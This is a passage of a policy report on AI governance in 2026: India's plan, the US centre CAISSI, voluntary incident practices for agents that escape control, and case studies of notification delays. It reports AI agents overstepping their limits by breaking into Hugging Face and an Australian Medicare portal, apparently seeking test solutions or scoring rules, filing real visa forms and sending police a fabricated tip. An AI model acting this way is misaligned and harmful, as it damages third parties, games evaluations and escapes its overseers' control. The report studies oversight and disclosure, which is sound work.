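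The AI Safety Institute appears to be behind schedule, although the plan gave it no deadline. Krishnan wrote in the foreword to the Guidelines that the government had already established it. A year later, Mint reported that efforts to make it operational were still under way, and according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, the government was only considering such an institute. It has probably been formally established but cannot yet do much testing. That would affect several parts of the plan, because the Governance Group consists of ministers, senior officials and advisers and has few technical staff of its own.

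### Existing laws or a new one

The committee concluded in 2025 that India did not yet need a separate AI law. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can already face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The data protection law covers the use of personal data without consent to train a model, and consumer law covers false claims about an AI product. Existing regulators also know their industries. In Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, an official said that strict rules from MeitY would affect every sector, including those where the risks are small.

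But the committee found gaps in these laws. The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives "intermediaries", which include search engines and cyber cafes, some immunity for content that other people create. An AI system that writes its own answers does not fit this category well, and the committee wanted Parliament to clarify who is responsible for its answers. It also warned that AI could help people get around the ban on revealing a foetus's sex, because the law does not specifically address software that reads medical scans.

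*India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025) argued that the committee blamed weak enforcement for many of the problems but offered nothing of substance to improve it. This seems fair, because the committee told regulators to enforce the law promptly and consistently but gave them no new powers and no enforcement target. N. S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the rules for online intermediaries were a stopgap and that the law should cover anyone who uses AI. She also wanted specific criminal offences to deter misuse.

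By October 2026 the government had changed its position. "Time has come for AI regulation," Vaishnaw said on 8 October, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. He promised a consultation paper within a month, and Krishnan said it would cover threats the government had not yet addressed. In mid-November the paper was still not out. Unnamed sources quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* said it might appear in December, with a 60-day consultation and possibly a bill in Parliament's Budget Session. They said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, which would be a clear break from regulating only the uses of AI. The timetable is tight because a consultation that opened in mid-December would end in mid-February, after the session normally begins.

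Even with a new law, companies would do much of the regulatory work. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* quotes Vaishnaw as saying that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". This makes it more important that the people overseeing companies are independent. Vaishnaw's ministry promotes the AI industry, and he chairs the Governance Group, which exists because of a memorandum he approved. A statute could give the group a more independent chair and set out its powers. The consultation paper is expected to ask who should regulate AI.

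People whom AI may harm have had a say mainly by submitting comments. An early draft of the Guidelines received more than 2,500 responses, including some from individuals and think tanks, and the committee drew particular attention to the risks to children and to women targeted by deepfakes. But neither the group the committee proposed nor the one MeitY created has a seat for consumers, workers or victims. The group can consult "other stakeholders" about AI's effect on jobs, while three industry bodies have permanent places on the committee that advises it.

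## The United States standards centre as contact point for AI developers

The American body that deals with AI developers is a small technical centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It employs some of the government's strongest AI specialists but cannot order a company to do anything, whereas India's AI Governance Group has senior members but few technical staff. In October 2026 the centre helped write federal guidance for developers whose own agents break their limits. At the time it had no permanent director, and the White House was reportedly taking over part of its management.

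### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's executive order on AI created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate advanced models, according to MeriTalk. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

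Lutnick's statement made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" within the government, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still used the phrase in November 2026. The centre is the contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. A developer can ask it, for example, to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The statement did not make the centre the place to report an incident or settle a dispute with a regulator.

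A single contact point saves work. The centre coordinates its evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. If five developers dealt separately with each of these five, they would need 25 channels, but going through the centre would take only ten.

The centre also represents the United States abroad against foreign rules that the government considers burdensome for American technology. This job fits less well with testing, because the same office looks for dangers in companies' models and defends those companies against other countries' regulators.

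### Testing agreements, taskforce and consortium

The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

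Under the agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they can also work in classified settings. By May, they had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST explains that developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators cannot tell whether it could have carried it out.

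A regulator would normally need legal powers to see a company's product this early, but the centre gets access because companies want something from it. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, as saying that the centre adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own testing. In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that the centre had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies, and that the agreements might help by giving it more resources. That would make testing easier, but it would also leave the government relying on the companies it was checking, as the Coast Guard relied on BP's vehicles and video.

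Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. Outside organisations take part through NIST's AI Consortium, now also called the SI Consortium. Its Task Group 8 covers what AI agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the intended participants as organisations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. Companies that might suffer from an agent's mistakes could more easily join NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, where over 400 people discussed how to manage AI incidents. NIST invited developers, incident responders and infrastructure operators, among others.

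### What the centre cannot compel

The centre can bring parties together but has no power to direct them. It cannot demand a model, delay a release, require a repair or fine anyone. Transformer's July 2026 opinion article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither federal officials nor developers have a legal duty to follow the centre's advice.

The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, used its legal power to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the model involved only days before Anthropic took it offline. But according to Transformer, the centre's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders.

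Lack of legal power cannot fully explain the American centre's weaker influence, because Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, and Transformer found that it had more influence across its government. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is an imperfect measure because some of the centre's work is classified. The British institute also had several times as much money.

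### Money, leadership and publication in 2026

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026). The article puts this at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one, or a little under $60 million, and said the British body had more than three times as many staff.

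In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the work would cost. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed in July that the centre needed more resources. He said it had trouble recruiting specialists who could earn far more in private companies.

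The centre's leadership was also unsettled. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

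In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. They had also made it take down the announcement of its May agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this account to people familiar with the matter, who also said that the centre kept testing models internally and that OpenAI had urged officials to preserve the centre's power. A company has good reason to prefer a civilian tester that cannot block a release over a security agency that might block one.

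The halt had at least one apparent exception. In November NIST's website listed the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. If the White House allowed reports on Chinese models but not American ones, the public lost the results it most needed, because far more Americans use American models.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, the Associated Press more cautiously cited two former officials who said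 the centre's staff had recently been asked to report *informally* to a White House office, which the article did not name.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also thinks that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president's staff could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

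The critics have more evidence so far. White House officials had removed one director and stopped most publication, while the extra influence and money were still only a possibility. But the centre's place in the Commerce Department had not protected it from either decision or given it much say over Mythos. Both views could be right. Officials who work beside the president's advisers may find it easier to get a dangerous model delayed, but harder to tell the public why. Developers might then become more careful about what they volunteer, since a test result could delay a release.

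The administration replaced Cairncross in November, so the arrangement has probably changed since the Associated Press report. On 23 November a White House official said that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would be acting national cyber director until the Senate confirmed a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the three officials still report to that office, they now answer to Clayton, who also chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

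### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October the centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while a company trains or tests AI agents. The work goes back to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for building AI into existing incident-response doctrine so that the government would not need to invent a separate system (quoted in Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides, *AI Incident Management*). The practices therefore adapt NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents.

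Members of Task Group 8 commented on the document, according to Executive Gov. Some of the organisations that would use the practices could therefore say whether they were workable. The members took part by invitation, and the three agencies issued the final text. Companies had less at stake in commenting than they did with the European code, because no regulator can fine a developer for ignoring the American practices.

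The document defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has imposed, including measures that keep people in charge of the agent. A "near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

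An AI system causes a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network. But the agencies also had other harms in mind, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders without permission or misusing physical equipment.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to practise paying invoices in a simulated bank. If the agent makes a real payment instead, that is a control incident. If it tries to and a safeguard stops it, that is probably a near miss. But if an attacker has hidden an instruction to pay in one of the invoices, the action counts as instructed under the document's definitions and is not in itself a control incident. The distinction makes no difference to whoever lost the money, but it helps researchers, who want to know when agents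 depart from their task on their own. It is less helpful in the first hours after the payment, when the developer may not yet know where the instruction came from.

The ten practices follow five stages.

| Stage | Practices | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Limit what agents can reach, plan how to stop them, hold drills and assess the risks |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define what each agent may do, watch for departures and protect the monitoring from interference |
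| Respond | 5–6 | Keep the evidence, stop the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7 | Repair the controls, check that they work and record the decision to restart |
| Report | 8–10 | Inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Developers should prepare on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They should have outside auditors check their safeguards, and begin a training run or test only if senior leaders accept the risk. They should also give outsiders a way to contact them, because the owner of an affected system may notice something wrong before the developer does.

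Keeping evidence is especially important with AI because an agent may behave differently when investigators repeat the same test. Participants raised this problem at the May workshop, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The developer should keep the model, the test environment and records of what the agent did. People should verify the key facts with help from AI models of a different family, since a related model might share the fault.

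Before restarting, the developer should show that the new controls would have caught the original incident. If the incident happened during training, the developer should also make sure the repair does not teach the model to repeat the behaviour or hide it better. The developer then writes a report on what happened and which risks remain. Its own leaders decide whether those risks are acceptable, even if another organisation suffered the damage.

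These practices would also apply to the centre. They are aimed particularly at organisations that test unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, and developers often send the centre such agents. If an agent escaped during one of the centre's tests, the centre would have to report the incident as well as receive reports about it.

### Whom the developer should notify

The last three practices cover affected parties, the government and the public. The table combines details from the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

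| Recipient | What the developer should share | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | A warning, then timelines and records of the agent's actions for their response teams | Not under the practices, though other laws or contracts may require notice |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incidents | Yes, where reporting laws apply |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near misses, including what the agent did and why | No |
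| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible | Only where another law requires it |

The American practices on warning affected parties cover organisations whose systems an agent only passed through on its way to something else. The European code of practice requires no such warning, but European reporting duties are backed by fines, whereas a developer that ignores the American practices breaks no law. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, though most affected organisations have nothing to do with Pentagon contracts.

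Courts could still give the practices some force. Frances Green, a lawyer and member of the consortium who wrote the National Law Review's account, expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A company that had never planned how to warn others might then find it harder to defend its failure to do so. However, Green notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. She advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. That protects the company but could make it slower to give a victim the timelines and records that the practices recommend sharing.

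Reporting near misses raises the same problem. Near misses are useful because they show which safeguards almost failed, and a developer could report one before anyone is harmed. But as Hoefer observes, a frank report can give a plaintiff or prosecutor evidence of what the company knew and when. The three agencies can recommend frank reporting, but only Congress can stop courts from using the reports against a company.

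### What affected parties still have to do for themselves

The document tells developers how to treat affected parties but gives those parties little advice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that this leaves out organisations that have never trained or tested an agent. The author sells security services and so has a commercial interest in making this argument, but two of the article's examples are persuasive.

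Many organisations keep their logs for about 90 days. If a developer takes three months to notice an incident and identify the owner of the affected system, that owner may already have deleted the evidence. Developers can preserve their own records, but these may not show everything an AI agent changed in someone else's system.

The second concerns access. The developer is told to cancel only the passwords and other credentials it controls. If an agent obtained access to an outside company's accounts, stopping the agent does not by itself remove that access. The company has to find and cancel the permissions itself, and it can do so only after someone warns it.

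Participants in the May workshop wanted contracts to specify who must give notice and what each supplier must do. Such terms would help a bank that buys an AI agent from a developer, but not a company whose computers the agent entered by mistake, because that company never signed a contract with the developer.

### Several agencies without a lead

A developer that follows the ten practices may have to report the same incident to CISA, the FBI, CAISSI and the NSA. The Super Intelligence Force is designing another process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The practices are instructions for companies, so they do not specify which of these bodies leads or which one checks that the affected party has received a warning.

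For a break-in, Presidential Policy Directive 41 gives part of the answer by putting CISA in charge of technical help and the FBI in charge of the investigation. CISA is in a poor position to do more. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration ended, and many of its infrastructure-company partners no longer trust it to help, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

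The directive is less useful when an agent does harm without compromising a computer. In the invoice example, the agent might make the payment using valid access that its developer gave it by mistake. The developer could report this to the centre, which could study why it happened, but the centre has no power to order a refund or make other developers check for the same fault. The bank's regulator has some of those powers, but the practices do not specifically list it among the recipients, so it might first hear of the incident from the bank.

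NIST plans to address some of these gaps. It intends to update its general incident guide with one part on attacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It also wants to set up a standing community of interest, which could rehearse incidents and share lessons. Rehearsals would let agencies and companies find out before an emergency if more than one of them expects to lead, or if none does. The White House or Congress would still have to decide who leads.

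## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the late notice to those affected

When an AI agent gets into someone else's computers, the developer usually has the best record of what the agent did, and the victim knows which systems matter. A regulator may be able to make them share this information. In 2026 the three had no agreed lead to coordinate them. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health-statistics portal in June and into Hugging Face in July, and a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. The Australian and US governments apparently did not notice until the developers told them, and the developers chose when to do so and whom to contact.

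### Three incidents in one timeline

The Australian dates below come from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. They are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, 17 hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Most of the Hugging Face dates come from Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Becomes The Hacker*.

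| Date | Incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (disputed) | Visa forms | Anthropic's test model files 19 applications |
| May 2026 | Visa forms | It files one application |
| By 26 May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing have reached the internet |
| 19 June | Medicare | An OpenAI agent enters the portal |
| About 11 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents break in |
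| 13–14 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It announces the attack without knowing the source |
| 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| By 12 August | Medicare | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | Medicare | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Medicare | Services Australia reads the e-mail |
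| 15 September | Medicare | It confirms the flaw in the portal |
| About 19 September | Medicare | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it |
| 23 September | Medicare | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 8 October | Visa forms | Anthropic tells American officials |

### A victim without an attacker

Hugging Face contained the break-in and told the police before anyone knew its source. On 16 July it announced publicly that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. They had been taking a test of hacking skills with their usual safeguards switched off, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

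For about a week, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI held the logs that could explain it. Nobody had the job of asking each developer whether the agents were theirs.

OpenAI might also have prevented the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team at the company had noticed by 26 May, about 46 days before the break-in, that models in testing had reached the open internet. OpenAI conceded in its 26 August report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

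### What the voluntary inquiries left out

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to tests of hacking skill. OpenAI published its own account and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conduct an outside inquiry.

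The investigators disagreed about what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face's team thought the agents wanted the test's reference solutions. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. A developer worried about stolen solutions would store them more securely, but that would do little to stop agents looking for the scoring rules.

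No public authority decided what these voluntary investigations would examine. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), Zaheed Kara says they produced concrete lessons but argues that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. He wants independent investigations of all sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. He also wants someone to check that developers make the repairs they plan.

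Relying on developers to come forward also risks late disclosure. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta also complained that OpenAI had not provided details of dozens of other incidents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’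 AI agent hack*.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done.

The suit is based on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The main federal hacking law is a poor fit because it requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than OpenAI spends every day searching its old test records for similar incidents. Bonta also wants an order that would make the company change its practices, and that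 order probably matters more than the money.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

The search of old records turned up the Australian breach. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. In all, the company's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

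The delay was 83 days in either country's own time. The usual figure of 84 counts from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the e-mail, 10 September. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days, and for the remaining 29 or more it knew but had not told Services Australia.

OpenAI sent its e-mail at 2.42am to an address where Services Australia accepts security tip-offs from the public. The e-mail described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this mailbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with the message. The agency's security team began to validate the flaw on Monday, after the weekend, and confirmed it on Tuesday.

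The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the e-mail. Services Australia spent part of that time verifying the facts before passing them on, as OpenAI had done on a larger scale. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, but Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI later said that Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had.

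### The inquiry and the search for a protocol

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared on 6 October before the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. He opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it wanted to establish more of the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said the company had learned it was better to give notice "even with partial information".

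Kwon also agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. Sending it counts in the company's favour, since it could have stayed silent. But a system that relies solely on voluntary messages to warn victims is less reassuring.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard as it went along, and that he wanted elected representatives to make more of these decisions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. A company under this much criticism has good reason to sound cooperative, but a clear deadline would also protect it from complaints that it disclosed a breach at the wrong time.

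Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern" and criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. His government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review of the breach and examined whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents and planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The committee's final report was due on 30 November.

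OpenAI promised that in future it would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. In mid-October it was still working with the Australian government on recommendations for a formal reporting protocol.

### The visa applications

Anthropic also searched its old records. It started in July with tests in which it had asked models to probe or attack computer systems, and later included ordinary tasks on real websites. According to Hoefer, the model that filed the visa applications was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

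News reports disagree about whether the AI agent filed 19 of its 20 visa applications in 2025 or 2026. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, cites a State Department official who dated the 19 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on *The Washington Post*, puts all 20 in 2026, with the 19 in August. The State Department therefore learned of the 19 applications 13 to 14 months after they were filed by the first account, or five to ten weeks after by the second.

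Anthropic contacted American officials directly, briefing the White House about cases involving government bodies and notifying each agency concerned (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). That was a better route than the Australian mailbox, though the company was dealing with its own government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded the next day that such notice was "not optional".

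A smaller incident found in the same search has clearer dates. On 18 July an Anthropic model, generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The notice came 81 days after the tip, almost the same delay as in Australia, but only nine days after Anthropic discovered it.

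### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California, OpenAI's home state, already had a law on AI incidents. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovery. But state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

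CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law covers incidents that involve death, injury or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, a chemical or biological weapon, or over $1 billion in losses from theft or damage. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face breach, and its known damage is far below $1 billion. Under this definition, a developer might not have to report an incident in which its agent cost a company $900 million but hurt no one.

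SB 53's reporting threshold works against the law's purpose. The law is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law leaves companies to manage their own risks and lets public bodies check their claims. Yet the year's best-known loss of control over AI agents did not trigger a compulsory report, and Fischer and Presta could find no agent breakout that had clearly met the threshold.

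If OpenAI alone had more than 80 incidents in testing, a low reporting threshold could bring an emergency office hundreds of reports from the whole industry, most of them minor. The office would need staff who could pick out the urgent ones. The Carnegie report lists how to sort reports among the choices California still has to make.

On 18 September Newsom asked the Office of Emergency Services and another state agency how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their recommendations were due on 16 November, the day Bonta sued. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027 with a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but they define a reportable incident in essentially the same way. A company would have to report the rare qualifying incidents faster, but it still would not have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

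### Singapore asks for real-time notice

By early October, Singapore's government agencies had received no reports of attacks by uncontrolled AI agents, but after the Australian case its ministers did not want to let others decide when they would be told. K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others for "full transparency immediately", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. He wanted governments to learn of incidents in real time and know exactly what had happened.

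OpenAI replied two days later through Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who said it would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. OpenAI did not accept a deadline, and Lehane said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

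A commitment to report a breach "immediately" means little if the company starts counting only when it feels confident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the breach in Australia after recording it. Shanmugam called the talks "a work in progress" in The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). He also acknowledged how much countries depend on the companies' technology and resources.

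That dependence may explain why Singapore asked before it legislated. According to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*, Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, had told parliament a week earlier that a rigid requirement could be counter-productive if it led companies to share less. She was talking about government access to AI models. The same worry could apply to incident deadlines, though it seems weaker there because OpenAI has said that governments should set them.

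On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small international pilot for incident reporting. Countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, and then on how to exchange it securely. Governments and businesses that use AI would report their own failures and near misses, so that developers would no longer be the main source of information, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong compared this to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The pilot could help countries learn from each other's incidents, but it will not warn the next affected party unless it also includes emergency contacts.

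### Early warning or verified facts

Lehane said that some organisations want a thorough analysis before they hear from OpenAI, while others want to know as soon as the company does. There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI, which had notified more than 100 organisations by October, is searching about 50 petabytes of data. AI models flag material for people to check, and some of it will be harmless. A false alarm could lead a hospital or a tax office to take a working service offline, and repeated false alarms would teach recipients to ignore later warnings.

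The Australian case supports earlier notice. OpenAI spent extra weeks on analysis, but Services Australia's staff still had to confirm the flaw themselves, which took four days after they opened the e-mail. In the meantime, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. An agency that deleted its network logs after 90 days would have had only a week left to save the records of the break-in.

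A developer can give both kinds of notice by sending a short private warning that separates what it knows from what it suspects, then following it with a fuller account. Kwon's promise of immediate notice and regular updates amounts to this. Shanmugam's request for exact information in real time is harder to meet, because the developer may not have it in the first hours.

A developer should warn an organisation once it has reasonable grounds to think that an agent entered that organisation's systems, even if it does not yet know what the agent took. Taking a few days to check first does less harm when the victim has nothing to repair, as with a false tip in a spam folder. Public announcements can wait longer, and OpenAI already lets the organisations identified in its review decide whether OpenAI names them.

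### What would have shortened each delay

| Delay | Length | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs at OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in | About 46 days | A faster response inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's detection to OpenAI's announcement | 7–8 days | A lead agency |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's discovery | Up to 54 days | Better detection |
| OpenAI's discovery to its e-mail | At least 29 days | A legal duty |
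| E-mail to Australia's national officials | 9 days | A lead agency |
| Visa applications to Anthropic's notice | 5 weeks to 14 months | Probably better detection |

OpenAI had already detected in May that its models were reaching the internet, so more monitoring alone would not have been enough. A duty to report near misses, which Kara recommends, might have forced senior managers to consider the matter. But most governments have few AI specialists, so an outside body probably would not have understood the warning and acted within 46 days.

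A lead agency could have helped most during the week after Hugging Face detected the attack. The police had a report, and an agency with a contact at every frontier developer could have sent each of them the signs of the intrusion on the same day and asked them to search their logs. OpenAI would still have needed time to investigate, so some delay would have remained.

In Australia, nobody knew there was anything to report for the first 54 days, so a lead agency or a reporting deadline could not have helped during that time. Detection can be much faster. When another OpenAI agent escaped its limits on 20 September, the company noticed within minutes, according to California's complaint. However, nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened.

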